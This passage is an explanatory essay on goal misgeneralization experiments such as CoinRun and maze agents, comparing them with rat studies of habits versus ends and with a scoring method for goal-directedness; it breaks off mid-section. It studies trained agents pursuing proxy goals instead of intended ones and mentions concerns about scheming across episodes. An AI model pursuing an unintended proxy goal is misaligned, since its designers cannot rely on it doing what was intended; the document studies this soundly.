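# Goal misgeneralization experiments as evidence of ends persisting across environments

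## What goal misgeneralization is, and what would count as an end that persists

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the objective its designers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent could still handle the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

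People have publicly discussed the possibility of goal misgeneralization since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). (An earlier version of their work used the term "objective robustness failure"; they took the present name from a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.) The agents in these experiments are small networks that play arcade games and walk through mazes, and they are very modest by the standards of 2026. The experiments are interesting because of what people infer from them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that the model will learn to pursue that objective rather than some stand-in for it. The word "pursue" suggests that the agent carried something from the old environment to the new one.

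Whether an end persisted in CoinRun is less clear than the word "goal" suggests. An *end* is a state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, so the agent changes its means when the way to that state changes. A *habit* is a response that past reinforcement has tied to certain cues, and those cues trigger it whether or not its former outcome is still available or worth having. Only the coin's position changed in CoinRun, so an agent whose end was to reach the far right of the level would behave in much the same way as an agent with a habit of running right in that kind of scenery.

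### How reward shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* is its learned mapping from observations to actions, and training gradually adjusts it so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. An *episode* is one run of the task, after which the environment resets.

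*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a typical setup. Agents move through mazes eight squares wide and eight high. Reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps regardless. An agent that reaches the cross on its sixth move collects 1 − (5 × 0.1) = 0.5, and one that takes longer collects less. Then a new maze appears. The agent's only input is a picture of the maze, which does not include the reward. During training, the algorithm uses the reward to change the network. After training, the experimenters use the reward only to measure performance, so an agent that walks to the wrong object in a test is not corrected.

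Many of these agents have two outputs, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, only the actor controls what the agent does. There are therefore two places to look for a goal inside such a network, and the goals found there may differ.

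The *intended objective* is what the agent was rewarded for in training, such as reaching the coin. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of environment used in training and in testing. Programs generate the levels of these games, so an agent can face a level it has never seen without any distribution shift. The distribution shifts when the experimenters change the rules for generating levels, for instance by scattering the coins. An agent can then fail in two ways. It may move clumsily, get stuck or die, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalization. Or it may move as skilfully as before but arrive somewhere the designers did not intend.

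### Why a proxy leaves the behaviour open

A *proxy* is a feature that went together with reward in training and comes apart from it later. Suppose someone trains a delivery robot in a warehouse:

- In training, the robot earns a point for reaching the loading dock, and a green lamp always hangs over the dock.
- "Go to the dock" and "go to the green lamp" both earn every point.
- In the test, someone hangs the lamp at the far end of the hall, and the two rules send the robot in opposite directions.

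No amount of further training in the original hall would favour one rule over the other. The puzzle is older than machine learning. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) recall the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which the question is whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots. Where such dots are usually flies, snapping at either fills the frog's stomach equally well.

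Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level (one layout of the environment) non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, *C*. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β after deployment, and the total reward in a level is scaled to run from 0 to 1. A policy that always serves the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training falls slightly short of the optimum, by some margin ε. If α is no greater than ε, training can end with a policy that is perfect for the proxy after deployment and falls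 short on the true goal by more than β times *C*. If the lamp is away from the dock in one layout out of a thousand, the lamp-following robot loses at most 0.001 on average, which training can easily fail to correct.

The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which policy training will favour. Langosco and colleagues conjecture that a learner will pick up a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended objective, when it rests on features that the network's design favours, or when it provides more frequent feedback. They also name two preconditions. Some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not in the test, and the training levels must vary enough for the agent to develop robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail as soon as the level changes.

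Training also leaves open whether the agent has learned a goal at all. The warehouse robot would earn points just as steadily if it had learned "turn left at the third shelf and keep going", which names no destination. Abdel Sadek and colleagues touch on this when they compare goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on superficial features. They write that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. Their theorem doesn't distinguish between the two, because they define a policy as any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A table listing the right move for every square of every layout would count as a policy.

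### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent in a new environment earns little of the reward it was trained on, yet its behaviour is better described as pursuing a goal than as not pursuing one. They make "better described" precise by comparing how probable the agent's movements are under each description. They call the reward that the agent appears to optimise in the new environment its behavioural objective. They accept that more than one behavioural objective may fit the same run. For example, the CoinRun agent might be heading right, or heading for a tall wall that faces left. One plausible candidate is enough to show that the failure exists.

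In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use a slightly different definition, in which the system's behaviour in the new setting must be consistent with some goal other than the intended one, and the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal there. They define goals relative to a setting, so the question is which goal fits the behaviour in that setting. They also state that the definition does not imply that the system represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims because doing so predicts its behaviour.

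The DeepMind definition applies well beyond reinforcement learning. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe a case with Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user a question, such as "What's 6?" This is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question. It is also exactly what we would expect from a routine in which a question always comes before an answer, and the definition does not require choosing between the two explanations.

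A habit can meet the definition of Langosco and colleagues, even though that definition looks stricter because it contrasts goal-directed behaviour with another kind. If a habitual response occurs at the right places and takes the agent efficiently to one spot, "it is heading for that spot" will describe the agent's path well, whatever produced it. Neither group claims more than that such a description fits the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for whatever scores highest on some inner objective.

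The published cases also call for care because of how researchers found them. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post by the DeepMind group, says that some of the group's examples arose unprompted, while others took repeated changes to the environment before the agent clearly pursued the wrong goal. The group left one attempt with a language model out of the paper because the model behaved oddly instead of competently pursuing a wrong goal. The best-known cases were therefore partly selected for looking purposeful. They can show that goal misgeneralization occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained system behaves as if it had any single goal outside its training environment.

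### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The experiments bear on a dispute about what goals are. Belrose and Pope use *goal realism* for the view that goals are real inner causes of behaviour and fundamental to explaining it. On the opposing view, *goal reductionism*, a system learns many "contextually-activated heuristics", or rules of thumb triggered by particular circumstances. Talk of goals is then a way of classifying the resulting patterns of behaviour, and observers may or may not find it convenient. In their essay, Belrose and Pope mainly attack an argument that future AI systems will probably scheme against their makers. Belrose later described the section on goal realism as a fallback argument for readers not persuaded by the main objection.

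Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming was the essay's target, draws a related distinction, but as a matter of degree. A system with clean goal-directedness has something like a slot that holds the goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a system with messy goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, and no one can say exactly where the goal ends and the skill begins. He also describes "sphex-ish" systems, named after a digger wasp known for its rigid routines, whose apparent purpose rests on brittle rules and vanishes when the inputs change slightly. He places humans somewhere in the middle.

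Within the training environment these views are very hard to tell apart. Carlsmith imagines someone who calls a model goal-directed but means only that the policy reliably gets high reward in training. This person makes no prediction that the model's behaviour elsewhere will point in any consistent direction. Nothing observed in training could show that such caution is mistaken, but behaviour under a distribution shift might. If behaviour in many altered environments keeps pointing towards one target, attributing a goal to the model helps predict what it will do. If the behaviour scatters, there was little to attribute. This is why experiments that move the cheese in a maze are relevant to an argument about the nature of goals. Scattered behaviour counts against the claim that the agent has one governing goal, but a reductionist can also accept consistent behaviour, as a pattern with an unusually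 short summary.

### Four things "persistence" can mean

An end persists if it outlasts some change, and the larger the change, the stronger the claim. Philosophers of biology use the word more narrowly. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) lists persistence and plasticity as the two signature features of goal-directed systems. Persistence there means returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity means finding the same course from different starting points. A homing torpedo has both. This kind of persistence occurs within a single run, and it is close to what distinguishes an end from a habit. The question about goal misgeneralization is what carries over from one run or environment to another, and in that context "persistence" can mean four things.

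The most modest kind of persistence is *persistence across levels*, where the agent heads for the same target in new levels of the game it trained on. The walls look the same and the controls work the same way, but the layout and the position of the rewarded object differ. Most of the founding experiments test for this. Since nearly all the cues remain, a habit could persist across levels as easily as an end.

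*Persistence across kinds of environment* is a stricter standard. The agent must still reach the target after the experimenters change how things look, how movement works or what it takes to get there. The more cues they remove, the less of the agent's success can be explained as a response to those cues. But the agent's skills also depend on those cues, so failure in a strange environment isn't evidence about its ends either way. This limits how far such tests can go with narrow game-playing networks.

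*Persistence through retraining* concerns a change in the agent itself. Brown and Young train agents to fetch one object, then train the same networks to fetch another, and find that values from the earlier stage survive the later one. These values are preferences, meaning tendencies to choose some objects over others when both are present. Such a preference could survive a great deal of training even if the agent never pursued anything for longer than one maze.

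*Persistence across episodes*, the kind that worries people who write about scheming, means that an agent pursues one project through many episodes, acting in one to bring about a result in a later one. An agent that goes to the corner in each of a thousand mazes has only repeated the same short task. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the agents are feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one moment to the next, and the environment resets after each episode. An agent can't build on what it did in an earlier maze, so these experiments could not reveal a lasting project even in principle.

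*Two concepts of an "episode"*, by Carlsmith, distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as one game of chess, from the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training directly pushes a model to care about consequences. The two can differ. In Carlsmith's example, an agent must choose each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If a day counts as an episode, whether training pushes the agent to give up its point can depend on the training method. David Krueger and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simple agents in 2020. The ordinary policy-gradient method taught them to keep the point, whereas Q-learning, with certain settings, taught some of them to give it away most of the time. A model's goal might also extend beyond the incentivized episode. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could in principle learn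 to maximise gold coins over all time, since both goals could produce the same behaviour in those ten minutes.

### One end, a habit, or several tendencies

Three readings of a goal misgeneralization experiment are worth testing case by case. The simplest is that the agent has a single end, and it is the wrong one. On this reading, the lamp-following robot is trying to reach the lamp and will find another route if someone blocks the aisle.

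On the habit reading, the robot has learned what to do at each familiar spot, and its behaviour looks purposeful as long as the spots stay familiar. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) give an example in *Bad Habits*. Their agent starts at the left of a maze, where it sees a green or a purple signal, and must travel to the goal of the same colour at the right. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal shows only at the start, but a trained agent doesn't need to remember it, because it takes a different path for each colour and can then choose the goal from its position alone. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. Average reward over ten trials dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer choose the correct goal.

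The agents in that maze created the correlation between place and colour themselves, by always walking the same way. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The later *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses "habit" for shortcuts of this kind, which work only along the routes an agent normally takes. Suau and colleagues contrast their case with that of Langosco and colleagues, where the experimenters built the correlation in on purpose. They summarise those earlier experiments by saying that agents may use features of the environment as proxies "for choosing their actions", which describes the CoinRun result without attributing a goal to the agent.

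On the remaining reading, the agent has several tendencies, and the context determines which one guides its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reach this view in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, where they write that a network that only sometimes goes to the cheese in a maze "pursues multiple, context-dependent goals". Each tendency might be flexible, unlike a habit, but no single target would account for everything the agent does. Mini and colleagues call these tendencies goals, though goal reductionists would see them as heuristics.

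The readings predict different behavior when the aisle is blocked. A robot with the lamp as its end should take a detour, while a robot with a habit should stall or turn where it has always turned. If several tendencies share control, the robot may go to the lamp from one side of the hall and to the dock from the other, perhaps depending on which is nearer. Even a detour is not conclusive, because a robot that trained in thousands of halls, many with blocked aisles, could easily have learned habits for getting around obstacles, and its detours would then be part of the routine. The strongest evidence for an end is a change of means that training never rewarded.

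## How an end is told apart from a habit: rat mazes and a scored gridworld

Psychologists began looking for such changes of means in the 1940s, because they had the same problem with rats. A rat that has often found food in a maze runs to it quickly and makes few mistakes. An observer can describe the run as an attempt to reach the food, or as a series of turns, each triggered by the sights and smells of the maze. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) traces the dispute that followed. Clark Hull, who developed perhaps the fullest version of the stimulus-response theory of learning, favoured the second description. On his account, the link between a cue and a response grows stronger whenever the response satisfies a need such as hunger, until the cue triggers the response by itself. To keep human purposes out of the explanation, he advised thinking of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining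 robot". Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of the maze and the position of the food, and choose their turns accordingly.

### The same place or the same turn

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested rats in a plus-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. The rats started from the north or south arm, and the food was in the east or west arm. For some rats the food stayed in one arm, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For other rats the food moved with the start, so the same turn always led to it. The rats that had to go to a fixed place learned much faster than those that had to make a fixed turn, and the researchers concluded that heading for a place was the simpler disposition.

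But how fast a particular rat learns doesn't show what it has learned. A rat that found the west arm from both starts could have learned two habits, one for each start. Blodgett and McCutchan (1948) therefore used a single start and a single food arm, say north and west. Going to the west arm then meant turning right, just as reaching the coin in CoinRun's training levels meant reaching the right-hand end. To separate the two, they moved the only landmark outside the maze, a reflective disc, to the opposite side of the room. Most rats still made the same turn. But even a rat that followed the disc might only have had a habit of running towards it.

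Later experimenters put many objects around the maze and started the rat from the opposite (south) arm instead. A rat that repeats its right turn from there ends up in the wrong arm, while one that turns left reaches the arm where it used to eat, by a turn that had never earned it food.

Packard and McGaugh used this version in 1996. After limited training, most rats went to the old place. After extensive training, most repeated the old turn. Both kinds of rat run the same route in training, so the basis of the behaviour had changed without any visible change in the route. Not every laboratory finds this shift. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, 12 rats on a similar maze split evenly between place and turn on day 8 and again on day 16, although eight had switched in between.

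The original dispute faded in the late 1950s, when it became clear that what rats learned depended on the conditions. They tended to learn places in rooms with plenty to look at, and turns in bare rooms. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that "nothing in the nature of a rat" makes it a place learner or a response learner, and that a rat will use whatever relevant cues it has. Later brain research supported the idea that both kinds of learning are real, since place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum, a separate region important for habits. Stress can also make rats rely more on turns, as *Place vs. Response Learning* describes.

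One animal can therefore have both a habit and knowledge of a place, and a single test shows only which one controlled its behaviour that time. The opposite-arm test also works only because the rat has never started from that arm. An agent trained from every square of a maze has no unfamiliar starting point, and it could have a separate habit for each square.

### The shortcut

In the same year, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) went further and blocked the route in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. In earlier statements of Tolman's theory, "this rat expects food at location L" had meant little more than that a hungry rat would run down the path on which it had trained. They recognised that, on this definition, they differed from the stimulus-response theorists only in wording. They therefore tied the expression to a new situation, in which the rat finds the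 familiar path blocked and other paths open. The rat expects food at L if it then takes the path that points directly to L. Saying that a game-playing agent "pursues" something raises the same problem if the only evidence is the behaviour that training rewarded.

In the experiment, 56 rats learned to cross a round table, enter a walled alley on the far side and follow a path with several right-angled turns to a food box. A lamp behind the box was the only light in the room. After each rat had made the full run five times, the experimenters blocked the alley and replaced the rest of the route with 18 straight paths fanning out from the table, 12 long and six short. Three rats made no choice, and 19 of the other 53 (36%) ran down the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the long paths, four or five would have taken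 that one. Only 9% took one of the two paths closest to the original one.

Tolman and colleagues argued that the rats had not simply learned to run towards the lamp. The light reached a rat at 50 degrees on the direct path and at 40 and 60 degrees on the neighbouring paths. A habit of approaching the light should have spread to those neighbouring paths, but only five rats chose either of them. The rats had also originally reached the food by turning away from the light, then across it, and only then towards it.

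Later experiments have weakened the result more than this objection did. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had people explore a virtual copy of the maze. Those with no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the direct corridor. Another group trained with a light above the goal. When the experimenters moved the light by 90 degrees, this group chose unsystematically, favouring neither the old location nor the light. Wilson and Wilson took their data as evidence that local cues acting as beacons are important.

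Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. The lamp guided their choices in 6%, so the standard objection does not explain much of the later evidence either. Duvelle and Grieves also criticise the original scoring. If a rat first ran down one of the short paths, which led away from the food, Tolman's group ignored that run and counted its next choice. No known flaw, alone or in combination, fully explains why the first experiment succeeded when most others failed.

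Failure to take a shortcut is still poor evidence of a habit. To find the direct path, a rat must keep track of direction through several turns, and a rat without that skill could still be looking for the food. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* (2023) reports that people in another virtual version often searched inefficiently too, and it would be odd to infer that they weren't trying to get anywhere. When the usual route is blocked, a successful detour is therefore evidence of an end if no beacon explains it, but a failed one may only show that the task was too hard.

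### Making the outcome worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) took a different approach, now called outcome devaluation. They left the route alone and changed the worth of what it led to. A typical experiment, as *Investigating habits* describes it, has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters pair the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rat has an aversion to the food.
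3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count how often it presses.

The rat should now press less if it presses to get the food, but keep pressing if the lever triggers the behavior. The lever has to deliver nothing in the last stage because a rat that received the food again could learn directly that pressing has unpleasant results, which would weaken even a habit.

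*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* illustrates both points. Rats whose food had become aversive pressed the lever as much as other rats, but they visited the food tray less. They had evidently learned that the food was bad, but this knowledge affected only their tray visits. Once pressing produced the food again, those given saline instead of amphetamine also pressed less.

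Rats usually press less after devaluation if their training was moderate. Adams first found that this effect disappears with overtraining, meaning practice well beyond what the rat needs to master the task. Many other experiments have found the same pattern, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses it to check a computer model of the two processes. The pattern matches the plus-maze result, where rats at first went to a particular place but after long practice repeated the same turn instead.

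Overtraining does not reliably produce a habit, though. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Variety in responses and rewards may be one reason. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rodents on two responses that earned two different foods, and the animals stayed sensitive however long they trained. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reproduces this experiment in simulation. A striking cue, by contrast, makes actions less sensitive. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and rats that were sensitive after one session soon lost that sensitivity. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional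 process of instrumental learning*, found rats that were sensitive after eight days of training but not after two or sixteen.

These findings make it hard to use the amount of training to infer what a game-playing network has learned. Langosco and colleagues typically trained their agents for 200 million steps, which would count as overtraining in any animal experiment. But those steps covered 100,000 different levels, whereas a rat in a plus-maze meets the same junction every time.

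Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a machine version of the test. Their interest is in compulsive behaviour, which psychiatrists explain either by overly strong habits or by a weak grasp of which action earns which outcome. An agent learns responses to cues by earning rewards, with one copy trained briefly and an identical copy trained at length. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test the agent without feedback. If strong habits are to blame, three results should follow:

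- The agent ignores the devaluation only after long training.
- It still knows which response earns which outcome.
- It becomes sensitive again when the experimenters silence the pathway inside the network that links cue to response.

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the silencing, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways and its behaviour alone proves little. Silencing works only if the experimenters can tell the network's habit component from its goal-directed component, and few networks are divided that clearly. People are no easier to study this way. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining, and failed each time.

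The agents in the founding experiments pose a further difficulty because a trained policy never observes the reward. If the experimenters stop rewarding it for reaching the coin, it will behave the same whatever its internal workings. Retraining it without the reward would change the policy itself and defeat the purpose of the test. The loss of value therefore has to be visible on the screen, as it roughly is when there are more keys than chests to open or when shields remain in a world without monsters.

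Reinforcement-learning theory helps explain which agents could pass these tests. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish model-based agents from model-free ones. A model-based agent stores where each action leads and how much reward each situation gives, and uses this to work out its choices. If someone blocks a door or makes an outcome worthless, the agent only has to update a small part of its model to choose differently. A model-free agent stores the conclusions, such as the value of each action in each situation. One change in the world can make many of those values wrong, and the agent has to relearn them through experience.

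The successor representation is an intermediate design. For every situation, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other situation, with later visits counting for less. It calculates a situation's value by multiplying those expected visits by the current rewards and adding up the results. Such an agent can adjust at once when it learns that a reward has disappeared, but it will do badly when a door closes, because it learned its stored expectations with the door open. It could therefore pass the devaluation test and fail the blocked-route test. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a model-free method, which is a reason to expect stored responses, though a large network might still learn to do something like planning.

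### Scoring a path through a gridworld

The animal tests depend on an experimenter thinking of a revealing change. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead develops a score that applies to any recorded behaviour. In the paper's terms, an *agent* description of a system names something the system optimises, while a *device* description gives a direct rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

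Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this score. It compares two probabilities:

P(path | agent) = Σ_R w(R) × P(path | R)

P(path | device) = Σ_d w(d) × P(path | d)

The *path* is the recorded sequence of positions and moves. In the agent formula, R is a candidate goal. The gridworld is a maze on a 20-by-20 grid, and each accessible square is one candidate. The weight w(R) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the path, and it is the same for every goal. P(path | R) is the probability that an agent heading for R would take this path. The agent is assumed to make a best possible move most of the time and to slip with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. Σ means summing over all the candidates, and the result is called the agent mixture.

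In the device mixture, d is a rule that assigns an action to each observation, again with occasional slips. The observation is only the type of cell the device is facing: empty, wall, start or goal. Orseau and colleagues have in mind rules like "Go straight on until you face a wall, then turn right."

They treat the two descriptions as equally likely at the outset. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent description is the right one is then

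P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The probabilities of whole paths are tiny, so researchers usually report the negative logarithms, where a smaller number means a better fit. If A is the negative logarithm for the agent mixture and D is the one for the device mixture, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)).

Langosco and colleagues applied the score to four kinds of path, which they scripted to imitate ways a policy might generalize rather than taking them from trained networks. The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest route to where the goal used to be. The failed policy has memorized one route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the memorized route, which it then follows.

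| Scripted policy | A (agent) | D (device) | Published P(agent) | P(agent) from A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | 0.9999997 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| Failed | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | 0.047 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | 0.999999998 |

For the misgeneralizing policy, A − D is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The path is about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture, and P(agent) is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), or 0.9999999. The published 0.9999 appears to be cut off after four digits, since rounding would give 1.0000. For the failed policy, A − D is 72 − 69 = 3, and P(agent) is 1 / (1 + e^3) = 1 / 21.1, or 0.047. Rounding can explain why the published figure is 0.0674 instead. If both scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference is between 2 and 4, and P(agent) is between 0.12 and 0.02. A difference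 of 2.63 would give 0.0674.

The score separates the failed policy from the others, as Langosco and colleagues intended, but it does not show that the failed policy follows a rule. Guessing each of 50 moves with a one-in-four chance of being right would score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device mixture's 69. Neither description predicts the failed policy any better than guessing, and the device description scores better only because it is slightly less inaccurate than the other. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues' score gave a probability of 0.92 that a system moving at random for 100 steps was a device.

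The result can also depend on which goals the calculation allows. In another of their examples, a system heads for one coloured balloon and then changes course for another. The device mixture scores 64.5 on this path. An agent mixture with a fixed goal scores 92.1, so the system counts as a device. If the goal may occasionally switch, the agent mixture scores 30.3, so the system counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left switching out of their gridworld calculation, so a policy with several context-dependent tendencies could look like a device because no single square explains its path.

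The score depends only on the path, which is a more serious limit for telling ends from habits. A policy that is only a table of the right move for every square computes nothing about the goal, and it would keep walking into the wall if someone walled off a corridor. On the open grid, it would take the same shortest routes as the misgeneralizing policy and get the same score. The device mixture contains no such policy, because its devices respond to the type of cell in front of them and have no information about where they are.

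Adding these tables of moves to the devices would not solve the problem. If every possible table gets equal weight, a route of 20 steps over 20 different squares has a probability of one in 4^20, for a score of 27.7. For the agent mixture, picking out one of at most 400 squares adds about 6 to the score, and allowing for slips adds about 3. If each step has only one best move, the mixture scores about 9 or better. The agent description would fit far better even though a table produced the route, because naming a destination is a shorter way to predict 20 moves than listing them.

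Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. For example, they consider AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, a natural candidate for the agent description even if it is entirely reactive, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than a long list of weights. Their score measures how useful it is to describe a system by a goal, which is reasonable to measure regardless of the broader doubts about quantifying goal-directedness.

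### Tests for the trained agents

Five kinds of change can help to tell the two apart in a trained agent:

- *New start.* Place the agent somewhere it has never begun a run. An agent with an end should reach its usual target by unfamiliar moves, while a habit should produce the old moves or none that make sense.
- *Moved outcome.* Separate the rewarded object from the place or feature that used to accompany it. This shows which of them the behaviour follows, but a habit can follow a feature just as an end can.
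- *Blocked route.* Close the usual way and leave another open. A detour is good evidence for an end if training never included similar obstacles and no beacon marks the way.
- *Devalued outcome.* Make the target visibly useless and see whether the agent still goes for it. If it does, it may have a habit, or it may have come to treat the target as an end in itself, so the result needs another test beside it.
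- *Edited inner variable.* Find a value inside the network that seems to record the target, and change it by hand, as researchers later did with a maze-solving network. If the agent then finds its way to the new target from many different positions, something inside it works like a goal. If only a few moves change, the edit has probably reached a local response.

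## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

The best-known goal misgeneralization experiment is a moved-outcome test. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles, some moving, lie between them, and hitting one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

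Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analysed a trained CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image with the character always in the centre. The scenery scrolls past, so for much of a level neither the coin nor the wall at the end is on the screen. In the ordinary game the coin is always further right than the character, so it never appears in the left half of the image.

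*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained on the ordinary game and then tested on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent sometimes bumped into the coin on its way, but otherwise it ran past it to the right-hand end. In the DeepMind group's *CoinRun videos*, an agent trained in the same way reaches the end, stays there until time runs out and receives no reward.

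The DeepMind agents came from *Goal Misgeneralization*, which replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. The behaviour is therefore not an accident of one network, and it does not depend on the agent being unable to remember earlier frames.

### A few moved coins in training

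Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Even at 2%, the agent missed the coin and went to the end in roughly a third as many runs, although deaths and stalls became more common. Higher percentages reduced the misgeneralization further.

A rough calculation helps explain why so few levels make so much difference. An agent that only moves right will hit a randomly placed coin a little more than half the time. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, it loses its reward in just under half of those, or about 0.9% of all levels. The fully trained agent of Hilton and colleagues failed only about 0.5% of levels, so a loss of 0.9% is large enough for training to correct. This agrees with the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a proxy can survive training if the levels that expose it are rarer than the margin of error that training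 leaves.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, then tested the agent with coins anywhere in the level. The agent collected them reliably, including coins far to the left of any it had seen in training.

Something that agent learned clearly carried over beyond its training conditions. It may have had the coin as its end, or it may equally have learned to approach any yellow disc that appeared, since the coin is visible from a distance. For the agent trained on the ordinary game, the result shows only that these networks can learn to follow the coin, provided that doing so earns reward they wouldn't get by running right. In the ordinary game the coin always sits beside the end wall, so running right already earns the whole reward.

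### The wall that the agent could walk through

Papers describe what the original agent learned in different ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes its goal as "go to the end of the level". *Institutional AI* (2026) lists CoinRun under the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously, but calls what the agent learned "directional preferences". Koch and colleagues wrote of reaching the far right end, but they also classed the result as an "action space proxy", meaning that the agent had substituted a simple pattern of action, "move right", for the reward. These descriptions differ because an agent could move right without heading for the end of the level.

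By the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues had found a way to separate them. They first compared the critic's reward estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels, if changed slightly, would most change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to interpret, and the researchers allow that the coin might still have mattered somewhat to the critic. But together with the 950 images, the maps suggest that the critic responded mainly to the wall.

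The next test looked at whether the actor was heading for the same thing:

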